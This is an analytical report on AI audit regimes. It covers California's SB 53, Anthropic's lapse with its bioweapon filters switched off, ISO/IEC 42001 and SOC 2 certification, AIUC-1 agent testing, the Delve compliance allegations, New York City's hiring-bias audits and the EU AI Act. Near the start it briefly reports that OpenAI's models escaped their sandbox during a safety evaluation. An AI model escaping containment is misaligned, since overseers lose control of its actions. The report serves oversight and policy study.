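California has not announced any action over the three disputes. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta was already investigating xAI at the time, but over sexualised images. He was also building up his office's expertise in AI.

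Bonta later opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

The lack of public enforcement could mean that the office found no breach, that it is still investigating, or that it hasn't looked. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". On 7 December she introduced a bill to strengthen the law, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz endorses in *RTFB* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers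 want to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

### Anthropic's missing filters

xAI, Google and OpenAI had all published something that a critic could compare with their frameworks. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a much larger lapse that had left no public trace. Since May 2025 the company had used automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its newest models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, until April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers to help train them.

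About 50,000 people had access to the platforms over those eleven months, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often too loosely to stop even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so the company's reviewers received no record of the traffic.

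Anthropic then had one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 transcripts from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that could have had harmless or harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

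This is reassuring only if Claude Sonnet 5 missed few dangerous conversations, and nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of that. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reviewed the same report's section on misalignment, which is a separate subject.

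Anthropic published its previous risk report in February 2026, while the filters were still off. The company now says that report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

It is unclear whether the lapse broke a rule. The setting was meant for internal use, so Anthropic evidently did not intend to exempt tens of thousands of contractors from its filters. But its legal obligations may have been looser than its intentions. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its longer, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. If that is right, an auditor checking Anthropic's compliance with it could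 have passed the company while the filters were off. SB 53 was also in force for only the last few months of the lapse.

The rule on false statements might fit the case better, since Anthropic gave the public too favourable a rating in February. If nobody at the company knew about the gap, it could claim good faith. It would still have to show that the statement was reasonable, which would depend partly on how carefully it should have checked before publishing. An exemption for honest mistakes is fair, but it gives a company less reason to look for problems it would have to disclose.

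Outsiders had almost no way to find this gap. Anthropic's public products had working filters, and its published documents did not mention the platforms as a source of risk. A contractor might have noticed a model answering a dangerous question, but some contractors were assigned to ask such questions, so an answer would not necessarily have looked like a fault. In April 2026 an outside tip did expose another problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. That tip was about people breaking the rules, whereas the contractors on the unfiltered platforms were mostly using them as intended.

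Even an auditor inside the company could easily have missed the unfiltered traffic, because it never entered the filters' logs and a review of those logs would have shown no failures. The auditor could instead have sent test messages through every route to the models, but the list of routes would probably have come from Anthropic, whose own risk assessment had overlooked these platforms. Comparing the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the filters examined would have been a better check. The gap of 133 million would have been hard to miss if the first number came from a system that counted all of the company's traffic.

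Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it think "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely, and that is a reasonable conclusion for readers too. The company also deserves some credit for disclosing the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, felt moderately more positive about Anthropic after reading the report, assuming it had not left out the worst. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may have no such gaps, or may not have looked for them, and a ranking based on known lapses would place both kinds of company above Anthropic.

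## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports

Four months before the lapse on its contractor platforms began, Anthropic (2025) announced that an outside auditor had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The company called this "independent validation" of how it identifies and reduces risks. The certificate may have been deserved, because an auditor can find that a company manages AI properly without testing every filter.

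ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) requires an AI policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits, reviews by senior management and a procedure for correcting failures. Both a bank with one chatbot and a company that trains the most capable models can use the standard. Each organisation sets its own goals and decides which risks to accept. The standard includes a reference list of controls but, as Google Cloud notes in *ISO/IEC 42001*, it "does not mandate specific AI controls".

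Readers can easily mistake the certificate for an assessment of a model. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* describes IBM's Granite 4.0 language models as "ISO 42001 certified", when the auditor had certified the management system behind them. IBM's own wording encourages the mistake. Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* describes the certificate correctly but quotes an IBM vice-president who speaks of certification "for our flagship Granite models". Certifiers tend to be more careful. On an older certificate for Google's quality management system, EY CertifyPoint (2021) disclaimed "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

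### From scope to recertification

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for auditing management systems, and, since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, an additional standard for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces rules from both.

The company first proposes a scope, meaning the activities, products and sites that the certificate will cover. Under ISO's definitions, the certified "organisation" can be one part of a larger company. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. This should stop a company from leaving out a dangerous step in making a certified product, but it can still leave out a whole product.

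The company also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out any of the controls in the standard's reference list. For example, a company that only uses other companies' models might leave out controls on training data.

Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company needs to withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier judges whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, it must postpone the audit. The certificate does not have to mention any material the company withheld.

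In stage 1, the auditors review the system's design on paper and assess whether the company is ready for stage 2. They point out weaknesses that could count against it then, so the company can fix them first. In stage 2, they check whether the system works and whether the company follows its own policies and procedures, by interviewing a sample of staff, watching a sample of processes and reading a sample of records. If a developer has made its safety framework part of the management system, stage 2 could check some of the framework's commitments, but the rules don't require the auditors to run a model or attack its safeguards.

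The auditors recommend whether to certify the company, and someone else at the certifier decides. If the auditors found a serious failure, called a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify that the company has fixed it. If the certifier cannot verify the fix within six months of stage 2, the auditors must repeat that stage. A minor nonconformity requires only an acceptable plan to fix it, so a company can receive its certificate while small failures remain.

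A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return for a surveillance visit in each of the first two years, and in the third they review the whole management system for recertification. Surveillance visits may cover only part of the management system, but they always include earlier failures, complaints and changes. The company knows the dates and the auditors' names in advance and can object to a particular auditor, but certifiers may also visit unannounced, for instance to investigate a complaint. A developer that releases a new model every two months would release about six between annual visits.

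### Who checks the certifier

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), gives accreditation bodies AI-specific rules to check certifiers against. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security or data protection, or carry out their internal audits. Each auditor needs at least four years' work experience in IT or data protection, and at least one year with AI systems. That is probably enough to tell whether a company holds its scheduled risk reviews, but probably not to judge a test of whether a model can help build biological weapons, though the team may bring in technical experts.

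AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Both certifications came before ISO published the AI-specific rules for certifiers.

Schellman, an American audit firm, certified both companies as well as the management system for IBM's Granite models. ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredits Schellman. The British certifier BSI has accreditation from both a British and a Dutch body, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Accreditation bodies assess one another and agree to recognise each other's decisions, so a certificate issued under an American accreditation should also be accepted in Britain. Companies therefore don't have to repeat the audit in every country, but a buyer may be relying on a foreign accreditation body it knows nothing about.

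ISO publishes the standards but does not certify companies or accredit certifiers. Even large companies blur this: Microsoft describes its certifier, Mastermind, as "ISO-accredited".

### One certificate, line by line

Automation Anywhere, which sells AI agents for office work, has published its certificate. These are the main lines of A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025).

| Line on the certificate | What it tells a reader | What it leaves out |
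|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The standard and its edition | Which of the standard's controls the company uses |
| Certificate AIMS-AU-102125, version 1.0 | A number that readers can check with the certifier | |
| First certified and issued on 21 October 2025 | This is the company's first certificate | When the auditors visited and for how long |
| Expires on 21 October 2028 | The usual three-year cycle | Whether the company passes its surveillance visits |
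| Statement of applicability, version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | Which list of controls the auditors used | The list itself |
| Relates to the management system "as defined by the scope" | The certificate has limits | The condition of anything outside them |
| A-LIGN monitors the company during the term | Auditors will return | What they find |

An outsider would probably learn more from the statement of applicability than from all the other lines combined, because it shows which controls the company decided it did not need. The version here was more than four months old when A-LIGN issued the certificate.

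The scope of certificates varies widely between companies. AWS's first certificate covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. ServiceNow describes its scope as "limited to" the management system that supports its AI products. The British IT company ANS has a certificate from LRQA (2025) for its role as a user of AI. Auditdata, a Danish company, has one for using AI in software development, consulting and internal work. All four companies can truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but only some of the certificates cover AI that the company supplies to others.

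Anthropic's announcement does not give the certificate's scope, and neither does the entry in a public register, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products and tells readers to request copies through its online portal. These sources do not show whether the scope included the contractor platforms. Anyone can ask the certifier, which must disclose a certificate's status and scope on request, except in unusual cases such as a security risk.

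The certifier treats nearly everything else as confidential, including the audit reports, the nonconformities and the choice of samples, but the company can release more. Microsoft, for example, offers the audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot alongside the certificate.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

A SOC 2 report covers narrower questions than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, in much more detail. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria in five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). Every report must cover security, and the client chooses which other categories to include. The client also describes the system that the accountant will examine and designs the controls to meet the criteria.

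A type 1 SOC 2 report covers only the design of a service provider's controls, while a type 2 report also covers how they operated, usually over several months. Type 2 reports list the accountant's tests and their results. They might show, for instance, that 2 of 25 former employees kept their access for too long, which an ISO certificate wouldn't show.

StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), an entry in an online directory, lists a type 2 report that covers OpenAI's API and several business and education versions of ChatGPT, in every category except processing integrity. Customers can get the report only under a confidentiality agreement, but anyone can download a SOC 3 report, a shorter version without the detailed tests. In OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), the table for business products has columns for SOC 2 and for two ISO standards on security and privacy, but none for ISO/IEC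 42001. A company can have a good management system without paying anyone to certify it, so the missing column doesn't show that OpenAI manages AI worse than Anthropic does.

A type 2 report could provide real evidence about the security of model weights, but only if the system the client describes includes the computers that train and store the models, as well as the product customers use. Readers must sign the confidentiality agreement to find out whether it does.

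The AICPA did not write its SOC 2 criteria with AI in mind, and KPMG expects a revision that covers AI. The AICPA has also drafted stricter rules on evidence and risk assessment for SOC 2 examinations. It had not finalized them by late August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

### Testing AI agents every quarter

An auditor can complete an ISO/IEC 42001 audit or a SOC 2 examination without simulating attacks on the AI product. In 2026 the AICPA and the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering that includes such attacks. It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast with one of AIUC's founders, describes thousands of simulated attacks and six areas of requirements, including security, reliability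 and risks to society.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the joint offering "a promising step" and reports that it includes quarterly retesting. Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February (Schellman, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in the offering.

Quarterly tests suit products that change often. Suppose a company replaces the model inside its customer-service agent in February, and the new model is easier to trick into giving refunds. An annual audit in December would come ten months after the change, whereas a quarterly test could find the weakness by May. The tests also provide evidence of what the agent does, which policies and meeting minutes cannot.

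However, the tests cover agents that companies sell or use, so they might not reveal what the underlying model could do without safeguards or how its developer uses it internally.

AIUC also has more control over its scheme than any one body has over ISO/IEC 42001. It writes the standard and, as the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out, accredits the auditors. The standard is linked to insurance through Lloyd's of London. Insurers who have to pay for an agent's mistakes have good reason to want demanding tests, but an organization that earns money from certificates also has a reason to make them easy to get.

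| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 type 2 report | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | Controls over a system that the client describes | Safeguards and behaviour of an AI agent |
| Must the checker test the AI's behaviour? | No | No | Yes, with quarterly retests |
| Who oversees the checker? | An accreditation body | Accountancy regulators and other accountants | AIUC |
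| What does a customer usually see? | The certificate | The full report, in confidence | The certificate |

Schellman offers more than one of these services, so a developer could buy several favourable reports from it. These reports would be weaker evidence than reports from separate firms, because one firm's mistakes or leniency could affect them all.

### The Delve affair

Some companies prepare for audits with software that collects evidence, such as screenshots of security settings, and organises it for the auditor. Delve, a start-up that sold such software, promised to finish in days a process that normally takes months. By the end of March 2026 it faced accusations of fraud, which IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) attributes to an anonymous whistleblower.

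In *Delve*, DeepDelver alleged that the start-up of the same name gave customers invented evidence of board meetings, tests and procedures that never happened. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve did the auditors' job itself, generating identical reports for its clients, and that the auditors who signed them were Indian "certification mills" operating through American shell companies.

The accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet of clients' draft reports, according to ComplianceHub. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 were nearly identical and shared a typing error, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. The leak also included drafts for ISO 27001, an information security standard. Delve's listing on AWS's online marketplace offered help with ISO/IEC 42001 as well.

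Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, Inc. reported. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. The use of templates explains part of the evidence against Delve, because auditors do reuse standard wording, and a shared typing error proves only that the reports had a common source. It would not explain conclusions written before the writer saw a client's evidence. Comparing the dates of the drafts with the dates of the clients' evidence would help show whether that happened.

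Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it. WeMoral adds that a class action followed. Inc. named Wispr Flow, 11x and Lovable among the clients moving to Delve's rivals, although Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable denied being a customer. Delve had clearly lost the trust of important partners, but none of these events is a finding of fraud. The accountancy commentator Blake Oliver had not verified the allegations, but in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* he found them specific enough to take seriously.

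### Who should have noticed

If the allegations are true, the auditors should have caught the problem, because their job was to test the evidence independently of the firm that prepared it. Auditors can normally take documents at face value, but not when one client after another supplies the same evidence. An auditor could have exposed an invented board meeting by calling one of the directors.

The clients were in an even better position to notice, because their managers had to vouch for the controls and their directors knew whether they had met. Some clients may have trusted the software without reading what it produced. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be legally liable.

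The auditors' overseers were less likely to catch it quickly. American accounting firms review one another's work, normally every three years, so a firm could issue hundreds of worthless reports between reviews. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has issued guidance to help these reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 work. An accreditation body should check the firms that issue ISO certificates, but Inc. reports that DeepDelver described some of the overseas firms as unaccredited. If so, no accreditation body was overseeing them, and customers could have discovered this by looking up the certifier.

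The promised speed should also have made customers suspicious. A type 2 report normally covers months of operation, so a company that starts with no controls cannot earn one in days. The copying was harder to notice. Confidentiality protects a company's security details, but it also makes it harder to spot an auditor who signs the same report for everyone. Each customer saw only its own suppliers' reports, and almost 500 of them could be compared only after a leak.

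ISO's rules bar a certifier from marketing its audits jointly with a consultancy, and require it to act if a consultancy claims that choosing that certifier makes certification faster or easier. It is debatable whether a software platform counts as a consultancy, but the danger is the same, because an auditor who gets most of their clients from one platform has a strong incentive to please the company that runs it.

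Delve's case is only weak evidence against the certificates of Anthropic, AWS and IBM. These companies used an accredited certifier with a reputation to lose, although they too chose and paid it.

### The case for certificates

Certification can improve how a company is run, even if the auditors never test a model. To get a certificate, a company has to decide who is responsible for AI risks, keep records, audit itself and correct its failures. Outside auditors return within a year, which makes it harder to postpone this work. The disputes over xAI, Google and OpenAI depended on missing records of tests, deployments and decisions, and a good management system routinely produces many of those records.

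Anthropic's lapse shows the limits of this argument. The first surveillance visit was due within twelve months of certification, so it probably took place while the filters were off. Either the contractor platforms were outside the scope, the auditors missed the gap, or they visited too early to find it.

Readers can learn little from published results about how demanding the audits are. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. IBM completed certification in under three months with no nonconformities, which Gauthier and Leist present as a sign of mature governance. Either a well-run company or a badly run one with a lenient auditor would get such results. In IBM's announcement, Desai calls Schellman "proud to be IBM's partner on this journey", which is an odd way for an auditor to describe its relationship with a client. A repeat audit by a second team, like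 the rechecks in Gujarat, would help show how reliable a clean result is.

Even a lenient audit leaves evidence outside the company. A certifier must keep its records on a client, including the audit reports, for the current certification cycle and one more full cycle. If California's Attorney General wants to know in 2028 what a developer showed its auditors in 2026, the certifier should still have the file and may be legally required to hand it over.

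## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to get an independent audit every year and publish the results. The audit compares how the software treats applicants of different races and sexes. The city was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). Anthropic, IBM and the other holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, by contrast, chose to hire an auditor. Job discrimination is a very different problem from biological weapons or loss of control, but researchers and a state watchdog have had several years to study how the city's mandate works, and some of its problems have little to do with hiring.

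### Who needs an audit

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Such a tool uses AI or statistics to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The law covers a tool even if it only sorts CVs at the start of the process. The employer, not the software vendor, must comply, although a vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use.

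The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs a software score and an interview equally therefore needs no audit, but it would need one if it raised the score's weight to 51%.

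An auditor is independent under the rule if they had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, do not work for the employer or the vendor, and have no significant financial interest in either. The department, which also enforces the law, does not approve auditors. The employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Unlike ISO's rules for certifiers, the definition does not expressly ban auditors from selling advice to the client.

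The employer must publish on its website the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. They can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

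### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. Dividing that by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The ratio for women is

28% / 40% = 0.70.

The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

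US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144, however, sets no passing score. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70, which would fail the four-fifths rule, has met the audit requirement and can keep using the tool, as the department confirms in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Other anti-discrimination laws still apply. In one of the department's examples of a valid audit, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

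When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This is easy to standardise, but it may not match how the employer uses the scores. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of those shares is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% and nearly all of them are men.

### Null compliance

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for the audits. The researchers started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added leading providers of internships, and removed companies with no likely connection to New York. They drew a random sample of 391 from the remaining 511. The students searched each company's website and its pages on two job sites for up to 30 minutes, as a keen applicant might.

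The researchers found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The true rate across New York may be lower, because the researchers had added employers to the sample that they already knew had posted audits. But the students could not see notices sent by email, and they missed two audits that employers later pointed out.

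The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or decided to keep a bad result private. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

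Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to file that decision with anyone or explain it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company that was covered said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer saying it didn't think it needed one.

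Some evidence also suggests that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search.

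The law penalises employers for hiding a bad audit result, but it also gives them a strong financial reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Publishing a low impact ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

### Inside the published audits

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The difference from the earlier study is smaller than it looks, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios. Nine low ratios, each in a different report, would have affected most of the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed.

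Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 28/150, or about 19%, and the ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.47. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 78/150, or 52%. Women would then be the most selected group, with a ratio of 1.00, and the ratio for men would be 0.77.

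Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits like these for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the unlikely worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure was still 28%.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when there isn't enough real data for a meaningful result, but they don't specify how to produce the test data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the scores came from a random number generator, so the audit could not have revealed any bias in the tool.

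Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same tool. An employer that supplied 200 of 100,000 records could post the pooled audit as its own, although readers could learn almost nothing from it about that employer's hiring.

The companion study, *Auditing Work* by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), helps explain why the data is so poor. The researchers interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often has the data and may not want to share it. Non-disclosure agreements between the two sometimes blocked the auditor's access. One auditor had to take "a very hard stance" with a vendor to get what the audit needed.

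Other clients had never recorded their applicants' sex or ethnicity. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is, although the city forbids guessed data. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that there was so little guidance on sampling that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors disagreed about what independence meant. Some held that an independent auditor could not give a client advice, while others thought that working closely with a client made for a better audit. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor, which the city's definition rules out.

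### The Comptroller's second look

The department could have caught some of these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

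The department had examined 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The state auditors went through the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

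As in Gujarat, a second team reviewed the same cases. But the state auditors identified potential violations without proving them, and one company may account for several. All 32 companies had also published something, so they were probably more careful than employers that had posted nothing, and the comparison provides no evidence about those employers.

The department had a formal enforcement workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

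The department also relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. When the state auditors tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because it had barely looked for any. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. However, Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state auditors found.

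The law does not seem to have changed since. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) described the same duties in August. The city has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026). The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work. It is unclear whether that will extend to hiring software.

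Connecticut drew on New York's law but left out the audit. From October 2027, its employers must tell people about the software and what data it uses. Cunningham and Witt add that courts there may consider evidence of testing for bias, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

### Lessons for safety audits

New York City's law defines the software it covers narrowly, leaves too much to the employer and relies on complaints for enforcement. Fixing one of these failures would leave the others in place. They matter to anyone designing safety audits, including those who will apply Illinois's law requiring annual audits.

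Even if employers were honest and inspectors thorough, the narrow definition would exempt a tool that counts for half of a hiring decision. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. California's SB 53 partly avoids the problem by defining large developers by their revenue and computing power, which are harder to dispute. But its requirement to report on "substantially modified" models is open to the same kind of argument, as the dispute over Google's Deep Think update showed.

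A broader definition would achieve little if employers could still decide in private that it did not apply to them. The city could instead require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. An employer that filed nothing would then be in breach, and the city could penalise false statements. A missing audit is much easier to spot in frontier AI, because the leading developers are few and well known. The greater danger there is that a developer chooses what the auditor sees, and it could leave out something like Anthropic's contractor platforms without intending to deceive.

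Relying on complaints works badly in New York because applicants who receive no notice may never learn that software rejected them. Outsiders know even less about an AI company's internal safeguards. The company's employees are better placed to report a breach, but a regulator would still need to inspect without waiting for their reports. Its inspectors would also need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit. The department lacked that expertise or did not use it when it reviewed the 32 companies.

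New York's formula for the impact ratio is a single division, and the result can't exceed 1 if auditors divide by the highest rate. Gerchick and colleagues still found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. AI safety has no equivalent formula. Its auditors have to judge matters such as whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker, so their results will probably be even harder to compare.

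## Self-assessment and outside checks under the EU AI Act

The European Union will let most companies that sell hiring software assess it themselves, whereas New York requires an outside audit but does little to enforce the rule. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and a company must declare that its system meets them before selling it in the EU. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of these models can follow a code of practice, and since August 2026 an EU regulator has had the power to demand evidence from them.

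### Internal control or a notified body

Some AI systems are high-risk because they help ensure the safety of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. Others are high-risk because people use them for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring and policing.

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under internal control, the provider (the company that sells the system under its own name) does this without anyone outside the company. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its quality management system against the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies its design and development process.

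The other route uses a notified body, an independent organisation (often a commercial testing firm) that a national authority has designated as competent for particular kinds of system. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and later returns for audits. It can inspect the provider's training and testing data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's are unconvincing. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model.

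According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, internal control is the only route for every use in Annex III except biometrics. A company that sells hiring software could pay for a private audit, but it could not get a notified body's certificate under the Act. Companies that sell biometric systems can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, but only if they have followed certain official standards. Makers of regulated products follow the procedure in the existing law for their product, and adding AI does not by itself oblige them to use an outside assessor.

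The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. For police, immigration and asylum systems, a public authority does the assessment instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added another exception. The Commission now assigns the notified body when its AI regulator, the AI Office, supervises a system that needs an outside assessment. The provider still pays, but it can no longer choose an assessor for being lenient. This will affect few companies, since it mostly concerns biometric systems that are part of a very large online platform or whose sellers also built the underlying model.

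### From the technical file to the CE mark

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the amendments marked, lists the provider's duties. The provider first compiles a technical file describing the system's design, data, risks and safeguards, with dated, signed test reports. The provider also needs a quality management system with procedures for testing, handling data, monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents.

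After the conformity assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system's compliance, and adds the CE mark. It must keep the technical file and the declaration for ten years. Providers of most Annex III systems must also register them in an EU database.

National authorities can demand the technical file and the training data and, in limited cases, the source code. A notified body sees the file if it assesses the system. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also ask for documents, but under the July amendments they must go through the authority that supervises the product. All of these bodies must protect trade secrets.

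Customers, job applicants and researchers have no general right to read the file. They can use the database to learn who sells the system, what it is for and roughly how it works, and to read the declaration and the instructions for use. Entries for policing and migration systems are not public.

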